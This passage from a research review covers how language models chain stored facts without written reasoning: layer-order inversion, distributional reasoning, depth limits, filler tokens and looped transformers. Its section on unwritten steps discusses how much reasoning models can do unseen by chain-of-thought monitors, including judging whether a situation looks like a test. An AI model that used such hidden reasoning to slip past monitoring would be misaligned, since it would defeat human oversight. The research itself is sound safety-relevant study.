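| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

When Llama 3 answers four-hop questions, the answer appears at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. In the example, the model would show signs of Tokyo before it had identified Lennon. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

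On average, the answer comes before the first bridge only in Llama 3's four-hop questions. The bridge's lead in Llama 3 shrinks as the chain gets longer, from 5.5 layers with two hops to 0.6 with three. GPT-J shows no such trend, since its bridge leads by 4 layers with two hops, 1.5 with three and 4 again with four. The four-hop average for GPT-J is based on only 42 questions, so it could easily be far off.

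Liu and colleagues' finding of no inversion for two-hop questions holds only for the averages. Among Llama 3's two-hop questions where both entities were decodable, the answer appeared before the bridge in 37%. The share rose to 46% with three hops and 70% with four. Either models often depart from the serial order even on the simplest questions, or the first layer at which Patchscopes finds an entity is a poor guide to the order in which the model computes things.

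### Recall and extract

Liu and colleagues explain the early answers with probabilistic recall-and-extract, which extends Geva and colleagues' account of a single hop. In this account, MLP sublayers in the early layers recall many facts related to the question, including some from later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the information that fits the answer.

Recall happens in two ways on this account. As a token passes through the layers, the model adds facts about it, so "Imagine" may first lead to Lennon and later to Ono. Liu and colleagues call this vertical recall. Horizontal recall happens across tokens. By the end of the question, the model has read that the answer is a capital and that the question concerns a musician's family, and together these details may already favor Tokyo. The model can therefore recall the answer at the last token without first working out every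 entity in the chain.

The researchers write the probability of an answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over possible routes $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

One route to the answer of a multi-hop question goes hop by hop, and another recalls the answer directly. Some researchers think the hop-by-hop route is the most likely one in many cases, which would explain why earlier experiments on two-hop questions found it. In their view, a model takes a shortcut when it relies on direct recall to choose its answer. They expect shortcuts to be more common in weaker models and with longer chains.

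The account is also consistent with back-patching, which would then work by strengthening early recall of the later facts. But a sum over routes can fit almost any result, because one can always give more weight to whichever route explains it. Testing the account requires measuring the weights, which Liu and colleagues do not estimate.

### How much weight the early answers can bear

Patchscopes is least reliable in the early layers, where the reversal occurs. Liu and colleagues note that states from these layers often produce nearly random text, which may mention a common country or city by chance. Because they record the earliest layer at which an entity appears, a single chance mention can make the result several layers earlier. This could easily happen when the answer is Tokyo, but will seldom happen when it is an obscure person.

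The second prompt might make this worse because one of its examples is Syria. Yang, Kassner and colleagues replaced Syria with the video game StarCraft in their version so that an example of the same type as the bridge entities would not influence the output.

To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of generated texts that were most similar to the question. For Llama 3 on four-hop questions, the answer still came first both ways they chose these texts, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 when they chose them for each question separately, and to 0.2 when they chose them from all questions together. A lead of 0.2 layers is too small to support a claim about how the model reasons. Similarity is also an imperfect filter, because a text about capitals may resemble the question even if the model hasn't found the right capital.

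Shortcuts are another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues do not describe filtering MQuAKE for co-occurrence between the head entity and the answer, and they keep every question that the model answers correctly if it also gets the single facts right. A direct link between "Imagine" and Tokyo seems unlikely, but links between other heads and answers may be common, and the words of the question alone could favor a well-known capital. Either kind of shortcut could make the answer appear early without the model recalling anything about the entities in between. Liu and colleagues count such links as direct recall, so this would be consistent with their account, but their result would then be more about shortcuts than about how models combine facts.

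The final answer also may not come from the early one. Llama 3 might show a trace of Tokyo at layer 4 and still retrieve Lennon, Ono and Japan in later layers before it outputs Tokyo. Something similar happened in the arithmetic experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, where all the values began to rise at about the same depth.

### What the interventions add

Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether early states at the last tokens affect the answer. They reversed the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues: they ran the normal question but replaced the activation at one token and layer with the one from a run with noise on the head entity. The effect is

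$$\mathrm{IE}(i, l) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patched}}^{(i,l)}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right answer, $i$ the token and $l$ the layer. A large value means that the answer depended on information from the head entity that had reached that point.

In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the answer more than replacing those at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing early activations at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the head entity. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall at the last token works like an intuition, which can influence the choice of answer and matters more in weaker models.

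In the table's layer averages, Llama 3 shows the answer before the first bridge, but its early states at the last tokens matter comparatively little. GPT-J depends on those states much more, but its first bridge comes before the answer at every chain length. Taken together, the two findings don't show in either model that an early answer replaces the search for the bridge.

The intervention also doesn't show what the early states contain. The noise affects only the head entity, so replacing a later activation removes whatever information about the head had reached it. That information could be the answer, the head's identity, or a bridge entity being passed to the last token. A more specific test would be to replace a trace of Tokyo at layer 4 with a trace of another capital and check whether the model's final answer changes to match.

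In deeper layers, disturbing the attention sublayers at the last token had clear effects, which grew with the number of hops. This fits both accounts, because attention would have to bring information to the last token whether the model had found the entities one by one or recalled many of them at once.

Liu and colleagues also looked at questions the models got wrong despite knowing each fact. In these cases, the later entities were less often decodable, particularly in the early layers at the last token. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the model recalled too little early on. But an answer should be harder to decode whenever a model fails to find it, whatever the reason, so the difference does not favor their account over serial recall.

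### Several candidates at once

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) proposes that a model can hold several candidates for the intermediate entity and work on all of them together. The examples so far assume instead that it settles on one entity, such as Lennon, before it starts the second lookup. Asked for the first letter of the color of a banana, a model may activate yellow most strongly, and brown and green less strongly. It would then activate Y, B and G in the same proportions.

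They tested the idea on 6,547 questions from Compositional Celebrities, using two LLaMA 2 models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each question asks for something about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its calling code or currency. For every question, the researchers used the logit lens to read the scores of 117 countries at a given layer, and recorded the scores of the possible answers at the output. They then looked for a matrix $Q_2$ that converts the first list of scores into the second:

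$$\vec{A}_2 \approx Q_2 \vec{A}_1$$

The matrix may differ between kinds of question, such as capital and currency, but it must be the same for every celebrity. If the second lookup operates on all candidates at once, one matrix should be enough to predict the scores of all the answers, including the wrong ones.

On questions not used to fit the matrix, the countries' scores about two thirds of the way through the models explained more than half of the variation in the final scores. For the first digit of the calling code, they explained 86% at layer 25 of the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B. On average, the middle layers' scores for countries predicted the output better than their scores for the answers did. The order of the candidates also tended to match, so a model that ranked France above Belgium in the middle layers would usually rank Paris above Brussels at the end.

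Many questions in Compositional Celebrities may allow shortcuts, so a celebrity's name could raise the scores of both France and Paris without one leading to the other. Shalev and colleagues also asked about 100 invented people, for whom no text could have supplied an answer. The matrices they had fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes. They got similar results when they asked for celebrities' favorite fruit and vegetables, which the models had to make up.

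Using invented people rules out memorized links, but not other common causes. For example, a French-sounding name could still suggest France and Paris separately. The researchers say their analysis doesn't establish causation, and they didn't change the countries' scores to see whether the answers changed too. The method also needs candidates that a single token can represent, so they couldn't apply it to years, the bridge type that models struggled with so much in SOCRATES.

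If Shalev and colleagues are right, the two lookups still happen in the same order, but the first produces a weighted set of candidates instead of one definite entity. The countries' scores rise in the middle layers and fall as the answers' scores rise. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude would then be an extreme case, in which the experimenter moves nearly all the weight from one candidate to another.

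### Answering without the words for the first hop

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report another result that seems to count against serial recall in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA by removing connections between sublayers and keeping those that mattered for a given fact. One two-hop question asked for the official currency of the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler. They found that the models could still give the answer when the words for the first hop were removed, which would leave something like "the official currency of Thierry Mugler".

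Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can answer some multi-hop questions after losing the first-hop knowledge. But Yao, Zhang and colleagues only removed words from the question, so the models still had whatever they had learned about Mugler and France. People don't have official currencies, so a model could easily take the shortened question to be about Mugler's country and go through France as before. It could also have linked Mugler directly with the currency. The result shows that models sometimes don't need the wording of the first hop, but it doesn't show whether they can answer without the bridge entity.

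Yao, Zhang and colleagues give no rate when they discuss the finding, but the screen that Biran and colleagues used relies on the same effect.

Their editing experiment gives more evidence about where the second lookup takes place. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention sublayer, carry information from the subject to the last token. In the original two-hop questions, one such head already extracted the answer to the second hop. This is consistent with the second lookup happening before the last token receives anything, or during the transfer. After an edit that changed Mugler's home country from France to China, the same head extracted "China", and the model answered "China" when asked for the country's currency and capital. The edited bridge was so dominant that the model did not retrieve the second fact.

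### Which form of the serial claim survives

The evidence rules out strict serial recall, in which a model always finds the entities in order and uses nothing else. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct route from Dallas to Austin as well as one through Texas, and models did much better on questions where shortcuts were available. The order in which entities become decodable is also too irregular to define the process, even for two hops.

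The evidence supports a narrower claim well, that for some two-hop questions, a pretrained model represents the bridge, perhaps along with other candidates, and a later part of the network uses that representation to find the answer. The best evidence is still that swapping the bridge inside the model changes the answer to match. We would not expect this if the model relied on a direct link or an early guess. SOCRATES also shows that models can succeed at a high rate when direct links are unlikely, at least when the bridge is a country and the question is usually about its anthem. The narrower claim does not require the bridge to reach the last token before the answer, because the second lookup may happen at an earlier token or while attention moves the information.

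The narrower claim does not settle how much the bridge contributes when a direct link is also available, as is probably usual for well-known facts. The claim has much less support for three and four hops. Llama 3 correctly answered 275 four-hop questions for which it could recall every fact involved, but none of the interventions replaced one bridge in such a chain with another to test whether the later entities changed with it.

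## How many hops can a model recall without writing anything down?

Serial recall should run out after a few hops. Each lookup needs the result of the one before it, and the model passes through its layers only once before it answers. If each lookup takes at least $w$ of the model's $L$ layers, the number of hops $k$ has a ceiling:

$$k \le \frac{L}{w}$$

Wang and colleagues' grokked transformer used five layers for its first lookup and three for its second. It would have had room for a third lookup only if it had done the first two in fewer layers.

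The model must also have the facts available at each hop. If any fact can follow any other, a four-hop question might need (Lennon, spouse, Ono) at any of its four hops, so the model might need that fact in four places. A table of direct answers takes no extra layers, but it grows much faster. With 20 relations, each added hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20.

### Training on longer chains

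To see how the requirements grow, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers from scratch (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*). Their larger dataset describes 500 people in five tiers of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as teacher or instructor, each leading to a random person in the next tier. Questions always start from the lowest tier, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training text states every fact and includes some of the questions with their answers. The researchers tested the models on questions left out of training.

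This world allows 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9% of unseen ones correctly. When trained on the same number of longer questions, it did little better than guessing, which would give 1%. The table shows its accuracy after training on more of these longer questions. In the curriculum columns, the model trained on shorter questions before longer ones.

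| Training questions of the tested length | 3 hops | 4 hops | 3 hops, curriculum | 4 hops, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 35.3% | 9.4% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 96.3% | 36.1% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 6.3% | – | 100% |
| 2,000,000 | – | 100% | – | 100% |

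The researchers count a task as learned at 80% accuracy. Reaching that level on three hops took ten times as many questions as on two, and four hops took ten times as many again. In a smaller world with 250 people and 10 relations, two, three and four hops took 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions. Models with up to 770 million parameters needed the same amounts in the smaller world, as did a pretrained GPT-2 in the larger one.

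Yao, Du and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. This is reasonable, but it rests on three chain lengths and a few widely spaced amounts of data, and they did not look for the smallest sufficient number of two-hop questions. The amount of data required fell as a share of all possible questions in the larger world, from a half to a quarter to an eighth.

To find the cause, they limited which relations could fill the first two positions of a four-hop question. With only one relation in each of those positions, 20,000 questions were enough. They conclude that the task needs so many questions because of the number of combinations, not the number of facts in a chain. But the change also makes the chain easier to shorten. If the first two relations never vary, each of the 100 starting people always leads to the same person after two hops, and the model can store that link directly. Only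 the last two relations still vary, so there are 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task.

The curriculum reduced the number of four-hop questions the model needed from 2 million to 100,000. The model also trained on 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000, less than an eighth of 2 million. Much of the reduction came from training on the shorter questions first. When the researchers mixed in the same shorter questions from the start, the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions in the larger world, though mixing halved the number needed in the smaller one. Even with a curriculum, four hops took more data than three.

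### One more layer for each hop

The researchers examined the model that had learned four hops from 2 million questions. Linear probes could find every entity in the chain only at the last token of the prompt. The researchers replaced the state at that token, one layer at a time, with the state from a question whose chain differed in only one entity. Changing the first bridge lowered the probability of the right answer mostly in layer 1, and changing the second did so mostly in layers 2 and 3. Later entities mattered in deeper layers.

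This is good evidence of serial recall in chains longer than two hops, where results from pretrained models had been irregular. The test showed that the right answer became less likely, but not whether the model switched to the answer that the new bridge implied. During ordinary training, the lookups for the different hops appeared together, at around step 17,000. With a curriculum, they appeared one after another, each using the earlier ones, which probably explains why the curriculum saves so much data.

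In the smaller world, Yao, Du and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using amounts of data that were enough for the 12-layer model.

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Models needed at least three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five layers on four-hop questions. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, but one extra layer per hop is what we would expect if models recall facts one after another.

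They also prove a lower bound on depth. In their questions the relations come before the person's name, so the tokens for the relations are processed without knowing whom the question is about. The last four tokens have the name, but they can learn about the relations only through attention. If the model has $H$ attention heads per layer and vectors of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, attention can deliver at most $4LpdH$ bits to those tokens. For a suitably chosen pair of relations, chains of length $k$ can amount to more than $2^{k/2}$ different functions from one person to another. The model needs at least $k/2$ bits to tell them apart, so

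$$4LpdH \ge \frac{k}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question, and whether the bound holds without this assumption is an open problem. The bound is also extremely loose. With 768-dimensional vectors, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the bound for any chain of fewer than a million hops. The accuracies in the table are much stronger evidence that depth matters in practice.

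The tiers fix each fact to one hop, so the model doesn't need several copies of it. If the same fact could be used at any hop, the model would probably need more data and more layers.

### Chains of real facts

Large pretrained models have many more layers than this, but their training text isn't ordered from short questions to longer ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) measured how many real facts these models can chain when they must answer immediately.

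In his questions, one fact supplies a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and another fact uses it. A two-hop example asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A three-hop example asks for the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Some questions also add 1900 to the number to get a year, a small step that isn't counted as a hop.

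Greenblatt chose facts that have little to do with each other and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may not need a separate lookup to identify him. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing facts and confusing wording explain little of its failure without written steps.

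| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. GPT-4, from 2023, reached 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. If Gemini had a 60% chance of making each connection between facts, it would have scored 36% on three hops, which is close to its actual score, and 22% on four. Its failure on four hops therefore looks more like a limit than like independent errors adding up, though the longer questions also use a different mix of facts.

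These scores are much higher than those of 2024 models on SOCRATES questions whose bridge was a year, where GPT-4o scored 5.7%. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt tried to avoid shortcuts by choosing unrelated facts rather than by searching training texts. Using better-known facts raised Opus 4's score from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini's from 60% to 53%. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimates a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the results.

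Llama 3 8B is unlikely to be better at serial recall than a much larger model that scores near chance on four hops. It may therefore have relied on shortcuts or strongly associated facts for many of the 275 four-hop questions it answered correctly in the study of layer-order inversion.

### Depending on an earlier answer

The models do much better when they can recall several facts independently. When asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, Opus scored 7.3% and Gemini 36.0%. The harder questions draw on the same starting facts, except atomic numbers. These models can easily name an element from its number, so most of the drop must come from having to do so after computing the sum.

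In another test, Greenblatt put tables in the prompt that listed every possible answer for each hop, such as the winner of the physics prize for each year, so the model only had to match strings instead of recalling facts. With the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Attention can access facts in the prompt at every layer, whereas a fact stored in the model's parameters may be available in only a few. The difference in accuracy between matching and recall therefore fits the idea that recall fails on longer chains partly because the needed fact isn't stored in late enough layers, although matching strings may also take fewer layers than recalling a fact.

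### What filler tokens can add

Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect on both the mathematics and the multi-hop questions.

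Extra tokens add positions but no layers. The state at position $i$ in layer $l$ depends only on states one layer below, at the same and earlier positions:

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Without writing down an intermediate answer, a model can't perform more dependent steps in sequence than it has layers, however many tokens follow the question. Writing down the bridge, which is the answer to one hop that the next hop needs, lets the next lookup start again from the first layer. Counting from 1 to 300 doesn't do this, because the numbers don't carry an intermediate answer back to the first layer.

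Filler could still help by giving the model more positions to compute in. Several positions can draw on the whole question and retrieve different facts or hold different candidates, so the position that gives the answer no longer has to do everything. More attempts at retrieving the bridge might also make it more likely that one succeeds early enough for the next lookup. Repeating the question also lets every word in the second copy draw on the complete first copy, whereas in the original question the model reads "element" before it reads "Tesla". None of this raises the limit set by depth, and consistent with this, four-hop accuracy stayed near chance.

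### Reading the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at filler positions. Adding dots after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions such as what the last letter of an Indian state's capital is, and from 31% to 61% on chains of equations given in the prompt. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the model using those positions to work on a question it has already read.

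Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek's middle layers gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, it gave only 3–4% to the question and 13–18% to the filler, and the filler positions attended to the question. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed one most clearly in the first few filler tokens and the other in later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two recalled numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had found both facts but failed to combine them.

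Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these states by copying the filler's keys and values, which attention reads from earlier positions, from one question into another. Both questions in each pair asked for a recalled number plus a given number, and only the recalled number differed. After the copying, the source question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, the answer changed in 35% of cases but matched the source question's answer in only 6%. The filler states affect the answer, but the model usually draws on other information too.

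When the model solved the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in earlier layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers, but spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler resembles an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, which agrees with the argument that filler adds room for computation rather than sequential steps. But none of their tasks chains two recalled facts. The additions need facts that can be recalled in parallel, the equations need no recall, and finding the last letter of a capital takes one factual lookup and some spelling. We still don't know what filler positions hold during a question like Greenblatt's.

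### GPT-6 Astra

The limit of about three hops may be out of date. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared OpenAI's Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions he wrote. In four of them, the model must find an airport named after an inventor, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Each of the four identifies the airport in a different way.

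| How the question identifies the city that the airport serves | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The reported reasoning token count was zero for both models. He calls the study unsystematic, and sampling one question 20 or 50 times is little evidence of how a model would do on others. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that knew only this could guess the element perhaps one time in seven. The 20% result on the longest version is therefore weak evidence that the model completed the chain. The 70% and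 62% results are harder to explain by guessing.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra also got a perfect score on a lookup task with up to 10 hops, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63%. That task doesn't test recall of real facts, so it is closer to Greenblatt's tables than to his questions. The improvement may be related to the architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers more than once. Subramani considers this explanation plausible, but Astra and Sol surely differ in other ways too.

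### Unwritten steps and monitoring

Developers read models' chains of thought partly to catch unwanted plans, but the accuracy results show that models can recall short chains of facts without writing them down. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of completing, without written reasoning, a task that takes a person about three minutes. They think this might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make complex long-term plans. The later estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, but it depends on ten hypothetical harder benchmarks that the researchers assume Astra would fail. Ward and colleagues stress that they measure what models could do unseen, not what they do hide. OpenAI's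 *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but the evidence it gives concerns Astra's control over what it writes, not the number of facts it can chain. Accuracy can't show how a model reached an answer, but Brauer and colleagues offer some reassurance that hidden states can. Their method used only hidden states to recover 82% to 94% of the intermediate values, on tasks where the researchers knew what kind of value to expect. Another language model interpreted the decoded tokens.

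## Can a model use one stored copy of a fact for both hops?

If a model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, its next forward pass can look up his spouse with the same stored fact it uses for the single-fact question. This would explain why, in the storage measurements by Johnston and colleagues, models that wrote the bridge needed little more than one copy of each fact.

Yao, Ren and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing on an 8-layer model that writes the bridge, and found a two-stage circuit. In the first pass, the lower layers retrieve Lennon at the end of "Imagine performer spouse" and the upper layers carry the name to the output. In the second pass, the input is "Imagine performer spouse Lennon", and the model retrieves Ono from the last two words alone. The model retrieves the bridge by layer 3 on in-distribution questions and by layer 5 on out-of-distribution ones.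 This delay doesn't affect the second lookup, which has a full pass to itself. Even a two-layer model can learn the task this way.

In symbols, with $x$ for the question, $b$ for the bridge and $y$ for the answer,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_b P(y \mid x, b)\,P(b \mid x)$$

Training on written chains teaches each factor on the right separately, whereas training on answers alone teaches only their combined result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on out-of-distribution questions reached nearly 100% with written chains. The model had learned the small group's facts in the order "Lennon spouse", but the second step of a written chain puts "spouse" before "Lennon". The model could therefore use a stored fact even when the words came in an order it had never seen for that fact.

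A higher ratio of composed to single facts speeds up generalization when the model doesn't write out its steps. But when the model wrote the bridge, Yao, Ren and colleagues found that a lower ratio made out-of-distribution generalization faster, as long as it wasn't too low. They suggest that extra composed facts take longer to memorize. Another plausible reason is that a model that can reuse its facts doesn't need many composed facts to push it to build a second copy.

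In another test, they ran the trained layers twice in a row and put a placeholder where the bridge would normally go. The model could still predict the answer at the placeholder, without writing "Lennon". So the model doesn't need to write the name, as long as the result of the first lookup gets back to the layers that hold the facts. However, the circuit had as many stages as the written chains in training had steps, so there is little reason to expect a model trained only on two-hop chains to reuse its facts for a third hop.

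### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, builds this reuse into the model. It has one block of layers, written $f_\theta$, and feeds the block's output back in as its next input:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)})$$

Suppose the block has $L$ layers and the model stores a fact in layer $\ell$. The fact is then available at depths $\ell$, $\ell + L$, $\ell + 2L$ and so on. A standard transformer with one copy of each fact can chain $f_1$ and $f_2$ only if $\ell(f_1) < \ell(f_2)$. With a second pass, the condition becomes

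$$\ell(f_1) < \ell(f_2) + L$$

which always holds, because no layer number in the block is greater than $L$. One copy should therefore be enough for any pair of facts, including loops such as Lennon's spouse and Ono's spouse.

The shared-weight model that Wang and colleagues tested is a looped transformer that runs a block of four layers twice. It eventually answered out-of-distribution questions, but they show its accuracy only as a curve. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* repeats the test on a world of the same size, at φ = 7.2, with one, two, four or eight passes through four layers. The one-pass model failed on out-of-distribution questions. Accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. The four-pass model also learned faster in hours of computing time, although each of its training steps takes more work. A standard 8-layer transformer, which has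 the same depth as four layers run twice, never succeeded.

The paper also reports that, in the standard model, the bridge became readable only from layer 7 onwards on out-of-distribution questions, which left hardly any layers for the second lookup. Wang and colleagues had found the bridge by layer 5 on such questions, so a late first hop can't explain every failure. In the looped model, restoring the correct state at the first relation, at any layer of the first pass, helped recover the answer. The second pass could then use the same stored facts.

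### What the upper layers had not learned

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested all four combinations of facts from the large and small groups. Their standard 8-layer model behaved like Ye and colleagues' model and failed only when the second fact came from the small group.

The researchers applied the logit lens at both relations to find where the model represents the bridge, Lennon. At "performer", Lennon had a high probability by layer 5. At "spouse", the probability of the relation itself began to fall after layer 5, while the probability of Ono rose. They therefore treated the state at "performer" after layer 5 as the model's representation of Lennon.

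They then tested whether the model represents Lennon the same way regardless of which fact leads to him. In a question such as "Imagine performer birthplace", they replaced the state representing Lennon with one from another fact that leads to him, such as "Ono spouse". If the two states are interchangeable, the model should still name Lennon's birthplace. They also replaced the state at "birthplace" with one from a question that has a different answer, so that the model couldn't rely on an answer already stored there.

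The replacement mostly failed early in training. States from large-group facts began to work as accuracy on in-distribution questions rose. States from small-group facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on questions whose first fact came from the small group. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was using the state. This test differs from the one Ye and colleagues ran, but it also supports the conclusion that the second lookup works once different routes to an entity produce similar states.

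Blocking attention at different layers showed where each lookup happens. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity lowered accuracy substantially in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. Training on "Lennon spouse" therefore teaches the model to look up the spouse in the lower layers, while answering "Imagine performer spouse" requires looking it up in the upper layers.

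This is strong evidence that the model needs the second fact in two places, at least in this design.

### Sharing layers also changes the bridge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four. They didn't add a separate loss to make the bridge resemble an input. They argue that sharing does this by itself, since the same layers have to process both the word "Lennon" and the bridge that the first pass produced.

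In the looped model, the state at "performer" after layer 5 and the state at "Lennon" after layer 1, when the model reads that name, are outputs of the same shared layer on its two passes. The cosine similarity between these states was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard one. For the second relation, the figures were 0.85 and 0.31.

The table shows the looped models' accuracy by where the two facts came from. The last two rows use real facts from Wikidata, written as sentences.

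| Model and facts | Both from large group | Only first from small group | Only second from small group | Both from small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama design, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 design, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Looping clearly helps where the standard model failed, but the size of the gain on invented facts is uncertain. In an appendix to the same paper, the looped model scored 80% when only the first fact came from the small group and 60% when both did. The number of layers may explain some of this, since deeper looped models did better and a 4-layer one scored only about 10% when both facts came from the small group.

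The Wikidata test is closer to ordinary language but still favourable to the model. The researchers selected 100 well-connected people and their neighbours, which gave them enough composed facts for a ratio of 7.2. They also capped each answer at 20% of the questions with the same pair of relations, so guessing the most common answer could score at most about 20%, well below the looped models. However, they report no results for a standard transformer on these questions, so the test doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from looping.

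Another experiment compared one shared copy with two separate ones. The researchers kept the upper and lower halves separate but trained the upper half directly on the input vectors of all the single facts. Accuracy was nearly 100% when only the second fact came from the small group, about 6% when only the first did (compared with over 80% in the standard model), and about 4% when both did. The upper half had the missing facts, but the extra training had disrupted its ability to use bridges reached through unfamiliar first facts.

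When they trained each half separately on all the single facts, the two low figures rose to 25% and 15%. Both were still well below the looped model's scores, even the lower ones in the appendix. Two copies of a fact can therefore work less well than one if nothing makes the first lookup's output usable as input to the second.

### A correct bridge that the second pass cannot use

Sharing layers does not always bring the two forms of the bridge close enough together. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on two worlds of 500 entities each, which had the same 50 relations but no entities in common. The training data contained all 5,000 single facts from each world and 10,000 composed facts from the first world only.

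After 3,000 passes through the data, the model answered 71.1% of unseen two-hop questions about the first world and 8.3% of those about the second. It recalled every individual fact after one run of the block, so both lookups should have been possible. The logit lens also gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 after the first run for both worlds.

The hidden state nevertheless differed considerably from the vector the model uses for the bridge as an input word, with a cosine similarity of 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second. The logit lens can still identify the right entity because "Lennon" only has to score higher than every other word. But the second run of the block has to work with the whole state, including the parts that don't resemble "Lennon".

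Fu and colleagues tested this by changing only the state at the first relation, between the two runs. If $h$ is that state and $w$ is the normalized input vector of the word that the logit lens ranks first, they replaced $h$ with

$$(1-\alpha)h + \alpha w$$

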